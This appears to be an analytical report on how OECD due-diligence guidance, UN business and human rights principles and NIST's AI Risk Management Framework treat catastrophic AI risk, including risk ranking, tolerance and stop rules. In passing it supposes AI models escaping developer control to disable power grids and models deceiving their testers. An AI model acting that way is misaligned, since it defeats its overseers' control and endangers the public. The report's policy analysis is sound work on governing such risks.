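# Joining responsible-business-conduct guidance to AI risk-management frameworks, and what becomes of catastrophic risk

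## Two traditions of corporate risk management and the question of rare disasters

Responsible business conduct (RBC) is the term the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for the standards governments recommend to companies on human rights, labour, the environment, corruption and consumers. AI risk-management frameworks, which are newer, describe how an organisation should find, measure and handle the risks of the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance that links the two. It draws on two older traditions of corporate practice, enterprise risk management and RBC due diligence, which differ over whose losses count. Neither was designed around very unlikely events that would kill large numbers of people. Advanced AI may make such events possible, so it matters whether the joined frameworks treat them separately or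 as one more entry in a company's list of risks.

The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy market economies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes measurement methods and technical guidelines. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. None of the three can compel a company to do anything. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the MNE Guidelines), which date from 1976, are voluntary recommendations from governments (OECD, 2023). Companies likewise choose whether to follow NIST's AI framework or seek certification against an ISO standard. Legislators do borrow from such documents, and the borrowed provisions then become legally binding. Anyone may also bring a complaint against a company under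 the MNE Guidelines to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and publishes a final statement but cannot impose a penalty.

### Harm to others

The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean the continuous process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for the harm to people, the environment or society that it is involved in. This is broader than the ordinary business meaning, the checks a buyer makes before a purchase. The OECD calls such harm an adverse impact, and an adverse impact that has not yet happened is a risk. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, the OECD (2018) notes that many firms instead use "risk" to mean a threat to their own finances, market position or reputation, and describes its own usage as "an outward-facing approach to risk".

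The process has six steps. A company first writes responsible business conduct into its policies and management systems. It then identifies and assesses the actual and potential adverse impacts of its operations, products and services, and ceases, prevents or mitigates them. It tracks whether its measures work, communicates how it has dealt with the impacts, and provides or co-operates in a remedy where it caused or contributed to harm. In its 2026 guidance on AI, the OECD stresses that companies carry out these steps at the same time and repeat them. The steps also cover suppliers, customers and other business partners, so a firm that trains a model has to consider the workers who labelled its data and the companies that use the model.

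The process also covers misuse. In the commentary to the MNE Guidelines, the OECD (2023) asks companies to take account of reasonably foreseeable improper use of their products. This extension is significant for AI because many of the worst outcomes that researchers discuss begin with a user who intends harm.

### Threats to the company

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company's system for handling all threats to its own objectives together. In the NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe its common purpose as protecting the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. The company puts legal, financial, operational and safety risks into one portfolio so that directors can compare them and decide where to spend.

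A company lists its risks in a risk register, with the scores, owner and response for each. Departments keep their own registers, which risk officers merge into an enterprise register. Senior managers then use the enterprise register to draw up a short profile of the most important risks. NIST still builds on this arrangement. Its October 2026 draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends technology risk registers as the input to the enterprise profile.

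Quinn and colleagues include a sample register for an invented organisation. Its top-ranked entry concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

| Field | Entry in the sample line |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2 |
| Priority | 1 |
| Description | An outside attacker uses ransomware and the financial systems become unavailable |
| Category | System and information integrity |
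| Likelihood | 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.9 |
| Exposure | 80% (high) |
| Type of response | Mitigate |
| Cost of response | $3.7 million |
| Response | Divide the internal network into segments; improve backup plans |
| Owner | A named employee, with a deputy |
| Status | Open |

Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact, here 0.81, or about 80%. A company can respond to a risk in one of four ways: accept it, transfer it (usually to an insurer), mitigate it or avoid it.

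Another line in the same sample covers a natural disaster, and the harm listed is that broken communications circuits keep customers from reaching the company. Exposure is low, at 12%, and the response is to spend $125,000 on business continuity insurance. The entry does not include harm to people living near the circuits, which would belong in a different kind of document.

The sample register for the whole enterprise has columns for financial, reputational and mission impact, but none for harm to outsiders. One of its ten entries is a flaw in product quality that damages the company's reputation and reduces sales. The entry rates high for both reputational and mission impact, but its likelihood is low, so its exposure is low and it ranks tenth.

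Risk managers do take some account of harm to other people. Quinn and colleagues list safety among the types of enterprise risk, and their definition of cybersecurity risk covers harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. In the sample registers, though, such harm counts only to the extent that it causes the company losses.

The commentary to the OECD's MNE Guidelines lets companies run both processes in one system, provided that the system goes beyond risks that are material to the enterprise itself and includes risks of adverse impacts on others. The two kinds of risk often overlap. *Human Rights Due Diligence* quotes a UN interpretive guide that distinguishes risks to human rights from risks to the enterprise, but adds that risks to human rights increasingly lead to risks to the enterprise, since a firm that hurts people may lose its reputation and its customers. This overlap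 is the practical reason to merge the two processes, but it is weakest for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### Severity, likelihood, tolerance and catastrophe

Under the OECD's 2018 guidance, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is the gravity of the harm, such as the extent of damage to a person's health. Scope is its reach, such as the number of people affected. Irremediability is the extent to which the affected people or environment cannot be restored to a situation equivalent to the one before the harm. A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds, though the OECD observes that harms of great scale or scope tend to be harder to undo.

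Likelihood is the estimated chance that a harm occurs. Most frameworks combine it with severity. According to the OECD's glossary for the 2026 guidance, both the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI framework define risk by the probability of an event and the gravity of its consequences. The frameworks weight the two factors differently, and for human rights the OECD gives severity more weight than likelihood.

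Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuing its objectives. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a company that allows email interruptions of at most five minutes during core hours. The company decides its own tolerance, though laws and regulations may limit its choice.

A catastrophic risk is a possible event, often of low or unknown likelihood, that would cause mass death or damage on a societal scale. For example, an AI system could help someone produce a pandemic pathogen, or it could escape its developers' control and disable infrastructure. Such an event would be extreme in scale and scope, and its deaths could not be remedied.

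### Why a rare disaster strains both traditions

There is no record from which to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. Quinn and colleagues advise risk managers to investigate previous events and the experience of similar organisations, which is sensible for ransomware but helps little with a first occurrence. They also mention formal techniques such as event trees, in which an analyst maps what could follow from a starting event and attaches a probability to each branch. These help an analyst reason about a novel disaster, but the probabilities at the root of the tree are still guesses. A very low guess can keep a disaster out of the risk register, because Quinn and colleagues accept that risks of sufficiently low exposure need not appear there. They do warn against overconfidence and against judging a threat by how easily examples come to mind, which could lead an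 analyst to underestimate a disaster that has no precedent.

Due diligence guidance partly addresses the problem of missing evidence. In the environment chapter of the MNE Guidelines, the OECD tells companies facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage not to postpone cost-effective measures merely because full scientific certainty is lacking. This form of the precautionary principle suits risks without a track record rather well. However, it concerns environmental damage, with human health and safety as a further consideration, so it would not obviously apply to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

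Another problem is identifying whom to consult. Due diligence depends on talking to the people a company might harm, and in its 2026 guidance the OECD advises companies to give priority to the stakeholders "most likely to be affected". A company can find these people or their union when the risk comes from a factory or a hiring algorithm. But a pandemic could strike anyone, so a company cannot identify the victims beforehand. In its 2018 guidance, the OECD suggests that a company facing a vast number of affected people may consult credible representatives instead. For a risk to whole populations, the natural representatives are governments, and perhaps scientists, who are unlike the workers and local communities the method was designed for. Risk registers hardly mention these victims, except as members of a public whose trust the company might lose.

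Remediation, the sixth step of due diligence, also fails in a catastrophe, because no company can compensate a million bereaved families, let alone restore what they lost. Enterprise risk management has a corresponding problem, because a company's own losses are limited. An accident that bankrupts a firm leaves its owners with the same loss whether it kills a thousand people or a million. If the impact score measures damage to the company, both accidents get the same score, and the firm has no reason within its risk register to spend more on preventing the larger one. Insurance does not solve this problem, since an insurer's funds are also finite.

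There is still a serious case for keeping catastrophic risk in the common list. Quinn and colleagues want directors to see every risk as part of one portfolio, since managers who handle risks separately miss the connections between them. A vast impact can also produce a large exposure even when multiplied by a small probability, so a catastrophe should in principle rank at the top of the list without special rules. And a company that concentrates on remote disasters may neglect people it is already harming.

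How far this argument holds depends on whether the likelihood estimate can be defended and whether the impact scale leaves room at the top for extreme harm. The sample registers leave very little. Ransomware in the financial systems already scores 0.9 for impact, apparently out of 1. On the coarser scale of low, medium and high, a leak of the company's intellectual property rates high for both reputation and mission, and the destruction of a city could rate no higher. With such scales, multiplying likelihood by impact cannot give catastrophic risk the weight that defenders of the method expect, and a framework needs some further provision if that risk is to receive the attention its size warrants.

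### Five tests of distinct treatment

A framework gives catastrophic risk distinct treatment if it requires a company to handle that risk differently from its other risks. Five questions about the framework's text can settle whether it does. The questions do not measure how well companies behave.

1. Is catastrophic risk a named category? A name gives the company something it must look for. General words such as "severe" or "significant" fall short, because a company can satisfy them with serious harms of an ordinary kind.
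2. Does any rule protect it from a low rank on the ground that it is unlikely? The sample entry on product quality shows what happens without one.
3. Does anyone other than the company set a limit? A government, a standards body or an international agreement might fix a level of risk that no developer may exceed. Where the company sets its own tolerance, it decides how much danger other people will bear.
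4. Is there a stop rule, a provision that development or deployment must cease when a stated condition is met? Advice to consider stopping does not qualify, since a company can consider it and carry on.
5. Is anyone outside the company told of the risk, or able to check how the company handles it? A complaints body such as a National Contact Point goes some way towards this, but it usually acts only after someone outside has become suspicious.

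A framework may pass one test and fail the others. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a risk executive who orders the organisation to avoid any risk that rates high for both likelihood and impact and would cost more than $500,000. If managers comply by abandoning the activity, the order works as a stop rule. But the organisation wrote the rule and can change it. A rare disaster would also never trigger it, because the rule requires a high likelihood.

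## The rule that the most severe harms come first: the UN principles and the OECD's 2018 guidance

The rule that a company should deal with its most severe harms first comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a professor and special representative of the UN Secretary-General, developed the 31 principles over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. They create no new legal obligations, but the OECD aligned the human rights chapter of its MNE Guidelines with Ruggie's work the same year, and its 2018 due diligence guidance includes a modified version of the rule. Applied literally, the rule would stop a company from ranking a catastrophe lower merely because it is unlikely.

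### How the UN ranks harms

Under Principle 14, companies of every size have the same responsibility to respect human rights, but the scale and complexity of their procedures may vary with their size and the severity of their impacts. The commentary defines severity by scale, scope and irremediable character, the three criteria that the OECD also uses. The UN human rights office's interpretive guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten employees that trades minerals from a conflict area and needs procedures to match that risk.

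Principle 17 describes due diligence in much the same steps as the OECD's guidance. If a company has too many business partners to examine them all, it should start with the areas where the risk of harm is most significant. The company therefore selects some areas to examine before it ranks anything.

Under Principle 24, a company that has to prioritise among impacts should "first seek to prevent and mitigate those that are most severe" or that would become irremediable if it delayed. The guide illustrates delay with unfairly dismissed workers, who may move away to find other jobs and then be hard to reinstate. The commentary treats severity as relative to the other impacts the company has identified. Neither the principle nor its commentary mentions likelihood.

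The UN's interpretive guide fills that gap. It acknowledges that standard risk assessment may treat probability as equal in importance to severity, but it departs from this practice for human rights. The low probability of a severe harm "does not offset" its severity, and cannot alone justify giving less priority to reducing the risk. Whether a company may legitimately delay depends largely on whether it could remedy the harm afterwards. The strongest wording is in a checklist, where companies are to ask whether their systems make a severe potential impact a priority "regardless of its probability". Elsewhere, the guide allows that probability may help to set the order in which harms are addressed in some circumstances.

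These passages have limited status because the UN states that the guide does not change or add to the principles. Even so, a company that ranked harms by likelihood would have a weak defence in saying that the principles do not forbid it, since Principle 24 orders harms by severity and Ruggie collaborated fully on the guide.

The UN also says that a company may not simply weigh the cost of preventing a harm against what it would pay if held to account. It may not offset a failure in one area with a benefit in another, as buyers of carbon offsets do with emissions. If an AI model speeds up vaccine research and also gives a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen, the faster research does not excuse the developer from addressing the pathogen risk.

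### What the OECD's 2018 guidance says about likelihood

The OECD guidance has two ranking rules, while the UN principles have one. Under the OECD's general rule, which covers every topic in the guidance, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should prioritise them "based on the severity and likelihood of the adverse impact". For human rights risks, however, severity is "the predominant factor in prioritising responses". An annex repeats this exception, calling severity "a greater factor than likelihood" for human rights.

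So severity outweighs likelihood only for human rights, which the OECD takes to include workers' rights. The environment, corruption, disclosure and consumer interests fall under the general rule. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI again describes ranking as "based on severity and likelihood".

Even for human rights, the OECD's wording is softer than the UN's, because calling severity a predominant factor leaves some room for others. The OECD illustrates the exception with a power facility that takes measures against loss of life in a natural disaster. It explains that a harm that can kill "may be prioritised even if it is less likely". The example resembles catastrophic AI risk because it involves a rare event and a large installation, but the OECD says "may" where the UN would say "should".

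Board Agenda reports that a commentator named Karmel criticizes the OECD for ranking risks by "significance" when companies already use the UN's term "salience" for the human rights most at risk. Karmel considers the terms similar in meaning and mainly objects to adding another one. The difference matters more for rare disasters, because the OECD defines significance as a function of likelihood and severity. A company that applies this definition without the human rights exception will rank a catastrophic risk lower if it is unlikely.

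The split also means that how a company classifies a harm matters. The OECD lists damage to human health as an indicator of severity under the environment, labour and consumer interests, and loss of life as one under corruption. A developer could therefore record the AI-assisted poisoning of a water supply as an environmental harm and rank it partly by likelihood. On the better reading, the human rights rule applies whenever people may die, even if the harm also fits another heading. A disaster that destroyed an ecosystem without directly killing anyone would be harder to bring under that rule.

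### The argument that the rule already covers catastrophes

From these texts one can build an argument that catastrophic risk needs no special provision:

1. An event that kills large numbers of people deprives them of the right to life, so it is an adverse human rights impact.
2. The event is extremely severe, because death is grave, the victims are many and nothing can restore them.
3. A low probability alone does not reduce the priority of a severe human rights impact.
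4. A company that has to choose should act first on the most severe impacts.

A company whose AI system could cause such an event should therefore address that risk before the system's lesser harms, however unlikely the event is.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The United Nations treats harm to the right to life as a case where severity may be self-evident, and a harm needs to meet only one of the three criteria to count as severe. The third premise rests on the interpretive guide and, in a weaker form, on the OECD's exception. The fourth is Principle 24.

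The first premise needs more care when the killer is a user of the product. The UN distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. One of its examples of a direct link is the use of medical scans to identify and abort female foetuses. A developer whose customer misuses a model may be in a similar position. It would then have to use its leverage over the customer to prevent the harm, but would not owe the victims a remedy. If the developer had contributed to the harm, for example by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards, it would also have to end its own contribution.

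The argument also assumes that the company has put the event on its list. In the commentary to Principle 18, the United Nations describes the purpose of an assessment as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people". A company can't identify the specific victims of a pandemic beforehand, so an assessor who follows this description closely might never list a pandemic.

### Imaginary disasters and foreseeable ones

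If probability does not matter at all, the rule can put a far-fetched harm ahead of every likely one. A maker of accounting software can imagine a chain of faults through which its product starts a war. The chance is negligible, but the deaths would exceed those from any other harm on the company's list, so the war would come first. If someone then imagined a larger war, that would come first instead. The company might also never get to the second item, because the UN tells companies to move on once they have addressed the most severe impacts, and nobody can reduce the chance of an imagined war to zero.

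The damage would be limited, because the OECD says that a company should always stop activities that are already causing or contributing to harm. Underpaid workers would not have to wait until the company had dealt with a hypothetical war. But potential harms of moderate severity would still have to wait, and the people who have to apply such a rule would soon lose respect for it.

Likelihood does matter, but at an earlier stage. The United Nations takes its definition of due diligence from a law dictionary, which refers to the prudence expected of a reasonable person in the circumstances. A company may face a legal challenge over abuses that it should reasonably have known about. If it could not reasonably have foreseen an abuse, its stakeholders will judge it on how well and how quickly it responds. A company therefore lists the harms it can reasonably foresee, then ranks them by severity.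 The accounting firm can leave out the war because no prudent firm in its position would plan for one.

This reply does not exclude catastrophic AI risk, since an event can be foreseeable without being probable. If scientists and governments have warned publicly that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer of powerful models can foresee that harm, even though nobody can say how likely it is. The OECD also says that claims about potential harm do not need complete verification before they trigger further assessment, and that companies should look at emerging issues as well as past impacts. But a firm that uses a chatbot to answer billing questions could reasonably leave biological weapons out of its assessment.

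The reply is weak because someone has to decide what is foreseeable. *The concept of 'due diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*, a law article, says that human rights lawyers understand due diligence as a standard of conduct, while business people understand it as a process for managing business risks. It criticises the principles for using both meanings without explaining how they relate. A court or complaints body applying a standard of conduct can ask what a careful developer would have foreseen, regardless of what this developer wrote down, but if due diligence is a process, a company that followed its procedures can say that the disaster never came up.

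For ordinary harms, a judgement after the event still has some value, because victims can complain and the company can compensate them. After a catastrophe, that judgement comes too late. The UN would judge a company that failed to foresee the harm by how swiftly it responded, but a swift response would also come too late. The foreseeability reply therefore answers the objection about imaginary disasters, but it leaves a great deal to the company's own judgement when that judgement matters most.

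### A rule about order

The more serious objection is that the rule only sets the order in which companies address harms. Principle 24 applies "where it is necessary to prioritize", which the United Nations explains as when a company cannot address every impact at once. The company remains responsible for all of them. A wealthy AI developer could address the risk of biological weapons, privacy and the conditions of its data workers at the same time, and the rule would then not apply.

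Even when the rule applies, it sets no minimum level of effort. A developer could start with the catastrophic risk, install a modest filter on its model, record the risk as mitigated and move on to the next one. This would satisfy the rule but leave most of the danger in place.

Other provisions partly fill this gap. Under Principle 19, a company that may cause a human rights impact should take the necessary steps to cease or prevent it. The UN also makes severity the most important factor in how extensive a company's due diligence processes should be, so a possible mass killing calls for far more than a modest filter.

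The OECD's text gives less support to the argument from severity. The OECD asks for measures "commensurate to the severity and likelihood" of an impact and makes no exception for human rights in that passage. Its exception for human rights covers only the order in which a company responds to impacts. A company could therefore put a rare catastrophe first on its list and still do less about it because it is rare. On this point the argument has to rest on the UN's version, unless someone can show that the OECD meant its exception to cover the amount of effort too.

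### The five tests applied

Neither the UN principles nor the OECD's 2018 guidance names catastrophic risk as a category. The closest equivalent is the UN's Principle 23, under which companies should treat the risk of involvement in gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance. In its guide, the UN lists genocide, slavery and torture among these abuses and says companies should always give this risk priority. The list could cover a government's use of AI to exterminate a minority, but it would not clearly cover an accident that killed a million people, because most of the listed abuses are defined by the kind of wrong rather than the number of victims.

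The UN principles protect severe harms from a low rank if read with the interpretive guide. The OECD's guidance does so only for human rights, and less strongly because it uses the word "may".

Neither the UN nor the OECD sets a limit on risk, numerical or otherwise, and no other outside body sets one under either document. States wrote the treaties that define the rights, and a company cannot choose which rights to respect. But a treaty right to life does not specify what chance of a mass killing is too high for a developer to accept.

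Neither the OECD guidance nor the UN guide has a stop rule that would reliably apply before a catastrophe. The OECD tells companies to stop activities that are causing or contributing to harm, although a company may draw up a roadmap if stopping is difficult for operational, contractual or legal reasons. This could force a developer to withdraw a model that is already helping attackers on a small scale, but it would be too late for a catastrophe that came without such warning signs. For potential harm, the OECD asks for plans to prevent and mitigate it, and says only that due diligence may in some limited cases help a company decide not to go ahead with an activity. The UN guide advises a company at risk of causing harm to "cease or change" the activity, so a company that makes changes can carry on.

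The two documents are strongest on informing outsiders. Principle 21 calls for any company whose work could lead to severe human rights harm to report formally on how it is addressing the risk, in enough detail for others to evaluate its response. The United Nations adds that independent verification can strengthen these reports, but does not require it. The OECD asks companies to publish the significant risks they have identified, their criteria for ranking them and the actions they have taken. Both allow companies to protect commercial confidentiality, and the OECD also allows for security concerns. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, security concerns could justify withholding much of what an outsider would need to judge the safeguards.

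## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Unlike the UN principles and the OECD's 2018 guidance, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes an instruction to stop work on an AI system that presents a catastrophic risk. Otherwise it mostly follows ordinary corporate risk management, in which each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The instruction's value depends on whether it can override that decision.

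In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI, so the same text must suit both a bank that buys a chatbot and a laboratory that trains the largest models.

### Probability and magnitude

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, a definition adapted from ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard. NIST does not say how to combine the two. An organisation may multiply them, as in the sample registers described earlier, or place them on a grid, but either way a low probability makes the risk smaller. The definition has no equivalent of the UN's rule that low probability does not offset severity.

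NIST is closer to the OECD on whose losses count. Its framework covers harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, so a developer that follows it would count a possible pandemic as a risk even if the company itself could survive one.

NIST also acknowledges that poorly understood risks are hard to measure, and adds that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low. This is useful when considering unprecedented disasters, because a company cannot treat a missing estimate as an estimate of zero.

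### The four functions

The working part of the framework is the Core, which has four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories describe a result for the organisation to achieve.

| Function | Purpose | Example subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management across the organisation | 1.3: procedures determine how much risk management is necessary, given the organisation's risk tolerance |
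| Map | Establish the context of a system and identify its possible effects | 5.1: the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified |
| Measure | Analyse, test and monitor the risks | 3.2: the organisation considers ways to track risks that present techniques cannot easily assess |
| Manage | Rank the risks and respond to them | 1.3: the organisation plans responses to high-priority risks, which may include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them |

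Suppose a company is training a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Under Govern, its executives set the company's risk tolerance and take responsibility for decisions about the model. Under Map, staff record the possible misuse, estimate its likelihood and magnitude, and make an initial decision on whether to build the model. Under Measure, testers find out how much help the model gives. Under Manage, the company decides whether to proceed, ranks this risk against others, and plans a response. It repeats the work as the model and its uses change.

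The estimate under Map 5.1 would be difficult. NIST suggests basing it on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. There are no incident reports for an attack that has never happened, so the company would have to rely on tests of the model and the judgement of biologists, which NIST's list covers only as feedback or "other data".

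Two subcategories of Measure help to keep such a risk on record. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are difficult to assess or have no metric yet. These improve on a plain risk register, from which a risk may disappear if its estimated exposure is low enough. But Measure 3.2 asks the organisation only to consider ways of tracking the risk, and tracking does not reduce it. A company could record every quarter that it has no good estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic while it continues to train more capable models.

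The company may also leave out subcategories. NIST says the Core is not a checklist and that some organisations may choose to apply only parts of it.

### The company sets the tolerance

In section 1.2.2, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any limits that existing laws, regulations or professional rules impose. Where no established guidelines exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, and under Map 1.5 they document it.

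NIST does not set a risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends heavily on context. A hospital and a film studio may tolerate very different error rates from the same model, so a single number for both would be useless. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, so it could not enforce a number. The argument from context is sound for most of the harms in the framework but weaker for catastrophes, since a million deaths are no more acceptable in one industry than in another. NIST could have left ordinary tolerances to each organisation and still described a level of harm that no organisation may risk without meeting some outside standard.

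Critics can appeal to the word "reasonable", since a company that accepted a substantial chance of mass death could hardly call its tolerance reasonable. But the framework assigns no one to review that tolerance, and reasonable people disagree widely about what chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI.

NIST concedes that there may be contexts in which a risk-management framework is "not yet readily applicable", to the extent that the difficulties of specifying risk tolerances remain unresolved. Catastrophic AI risk looks like such a context. Apart from what it says about stopping, NIST does not advise developers on what to do instead.

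### The stop rule

The stop rule is in section 1.2.3. Where an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", NIST says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the risks are "sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of such levels: serious harm is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

Only the last example, catastrophic risk, could apply to a rare disaster. Severe harms that are occurring or about to occur usually come with some evidence that something has gone wrong, but a catastrophic risk can be present in a model that has never hurt anyone. NIST does not require a minimum likelihood. It also applies the rule to development, which matters if someone could steal a model, or the model could escape its developers' control, before release. The OECD's 2018 guidance is much weaker here because it tells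 companies to stop only when they are already causing or contributing to harm.

Read literally, though, the rule is too strict for anyone to follow. If a risk is present whenever its probability is above zero, every developer of a powerful general-purpose model would have to stop, and so would a firm whose accounting software had any conceivable chance of starting a war. NIST presumably did not mean this, since it warns in the same section that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. But it does not give the threshold needed to separate a catastrophic risk that is present from one that is merely conceivable, and it does not define "catastrophic" by number of deaths, cost or any other measure.

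The only general threshold in the framework is the company's own risk tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, a company shows that a system it is about to deploy is safe and that the risk left after treatment is within its tolerance. If the company uses the same standard to decide what is unacceptable, its tolerance determines when the duty to stop begins. It also determines when the duty ends, because the company has to judge when the risks are "sufficiently managed".

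Two developers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both say they followed the framework. Suppose each finds that its model gives a novice some help in making a pathogen. One concludes that a catastrophic risk is present and halts training. The other adds a filter, decides that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and releases the model.

On a stricter reading, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk may not call it acceptable, because NIST offers the three cases as examples of unacceptable risk. The developer may decide only whether the risk exists and whether its safeguards are sufficient. This reading fits the wording better than one that leaves everything to the company's tolerance. In practice it may make little difference, because a company that wants to continue can say that the risk is too remote to count as present, and the framework gives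 no outsider the power to overrule it.

The rule also appears only in the background part of the framework, not in the Core, and none of the Core's 72 subcategories contains the word "catastrophic". Manage 1.1 requires the organisation to determine whether development or deployment should proceed, but includes no guidance on what to decide when a catastrophic risk is present. Manage 2.4 calls for ways to deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, which helps only after the system has shown a problem.

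Under Govern 2.3, the company's executives decide whether to stop, and they may also expect to lose customers or a lead over competitors if they pause. NIST acknowledges that the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives", and says that effective risk management needs commitment from senior leaders.

### Ranking, accepting and transferring

A company that does not stop still has to rank the risk, and the framework's two rules for doing so conflict. In its discussion of safety, NIST says that risks of serious injury or death call for the "most urgent prioritization" and the most thorough risk management. This rule does not depend on likelihood and resembles the UN's. It would put an AI-assisted pandemic in the highest class, but it would also put a warehouse robot that might kill one worker there, so it does not distinguish a catastrophe from a fatal accident.

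Under Manage 1.2, by contrast, an organisation ranks its responses to risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". A disaster can therefore rank lower because it is unlikely or because it has no known remedy. The second reason is perverse for a new danger, since the lack of a remedy is itself a reason for concern. If nobody yet knows how to stop a model from deceiving its testers, for example, a company could put that problem below an easier one.

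Manage 1.3 allows the company to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, even one it has rated a high priority. It makes no exception for catastrophic risks and does not mention the stop rule. To follow that rule, a company facing a catastrophic risk would have to avoid it by ceasing work, at least until it had reduced the danger.

Transferring the risk can protect the company's finances, and an insurer may insist on better safeguards, but an insurance contract does not itself make an attack less likely. When a company accepts a catastrophic risk, the harm would fall mainly on people who never agreed to the risk.

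Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the remaining risks to "downstream acquirers" of the system, such as firms that build it into their products, and to end users. Most of the likely victims of a pandemic are neither. NIST recognises in section 1.2.3 that the remaining risk affects individuals and communities as well as users, but Manage 1.4 does not cover them.

### From harm to society to harm to the enterprise

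In section 1.2.4, NIST says organisations should integrate AI risks into enterprise risk management rather than consider them in isolation. Handling them together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, should improve co-ordination and save effort. This creates a difficulty, because the framework deals with harm to society and enterprise risk management deals with harm to the enterprise, so at some stage a manager has to translate one into the other.

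Witte's October 2026 draft revises guidance that NIST published in 2023 on how technology risks should enter a company's overall risk portfolio. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), describes "aggregating and normalizing" risk information from fields that include cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and "super intelligence". Organisations can then express risk scenarios "in financial, mission, and reputational terms comparable to non-technical enterprise risks", and executives can divide resources among them.

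The last term means AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that an executive order President Trump signed in September 2026 made it the federal government's preferred name for the technology. Developers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that its official use was still causing confusion in December. The bulletin's use of the term does not mean that NIST has added a category for the most dangerous systems. NIST had already classed AI as a technology risk in 2022, when *Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Risk Outcomes*, by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, listed it with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

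For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the financial risk is the cost of lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and the reputational risk is a loss of trust among customers and investors. The mission column is more promising, because a developer whose stated mission is to benefit humanity could record mass death as a failure of that mission. This would be harder for a developer whose mission is to sell software.

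A good argument for making the translation anyway is that directors decide budgets but seldom read an AI team's test results, so a risk without a comparable figure may get no money. A company could also keep a separate record of harm to society and show it to directors alongside the enterprise figures. NIST says the draft recognises multiple ways to quantify risk, which leaves room for such a record. The danger is that the enterprise figures replace the original assessment, and directors see a large legal liability without learning that the event behind it could kill a million people.

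Witte also puts cybersecurity governance at the centre of all risk-management activities. This suits model theft better than misuse, because a customer who pays for a model and uses it to plan a poisoning has not breached the company's systems. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 7 December 2026.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

A NIST profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. On 26 July 2024 NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as NIST AI 600-1. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile is meant to help organisations identify the distinctive risks of generative AI and choose actions that fit their own goals and priorities.

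The profile brings the framework closer to naming a catastrophic risk. It covers twelve risks, and the summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons first. The others include confabulation (a model confidently stating falsehoods), data privacy, harmful bias, intellectual property and obscene content. The list is alphabetical, so the order does not indicate priority.

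To address this danger, NIST also proposes that an organisation prepare a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before it develops highly capable models. The organisation should also have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST suggests that organisations re-evaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable risk, including cases where large-scale harm could occur. This advice supports the stricter reading of the stop rule, since it would make little sense if the tolerance alone determined what was unacceptable.

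A company that uses the profile therefore has to look for a specific way its AI could contribute to mass death, but it still decides what test result would trigger the halt. The CBRN heading also covers only some catastrophes. A model that escaped its developers' control and disabled power grids would need no information about weapons, so the company would have to place that risk under another heading, perhaps information security.

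### A framework under revision

NIST is now rewriting the framework. According to NIST's AI Resource Center website, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This plainly affects Govern 3, the category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The instruction doesn't cover catastrophic risk, so NIST could follow it without altering the stop rule. NIST could also use the revision to define "catastrophic" or to move the rule into the Core.

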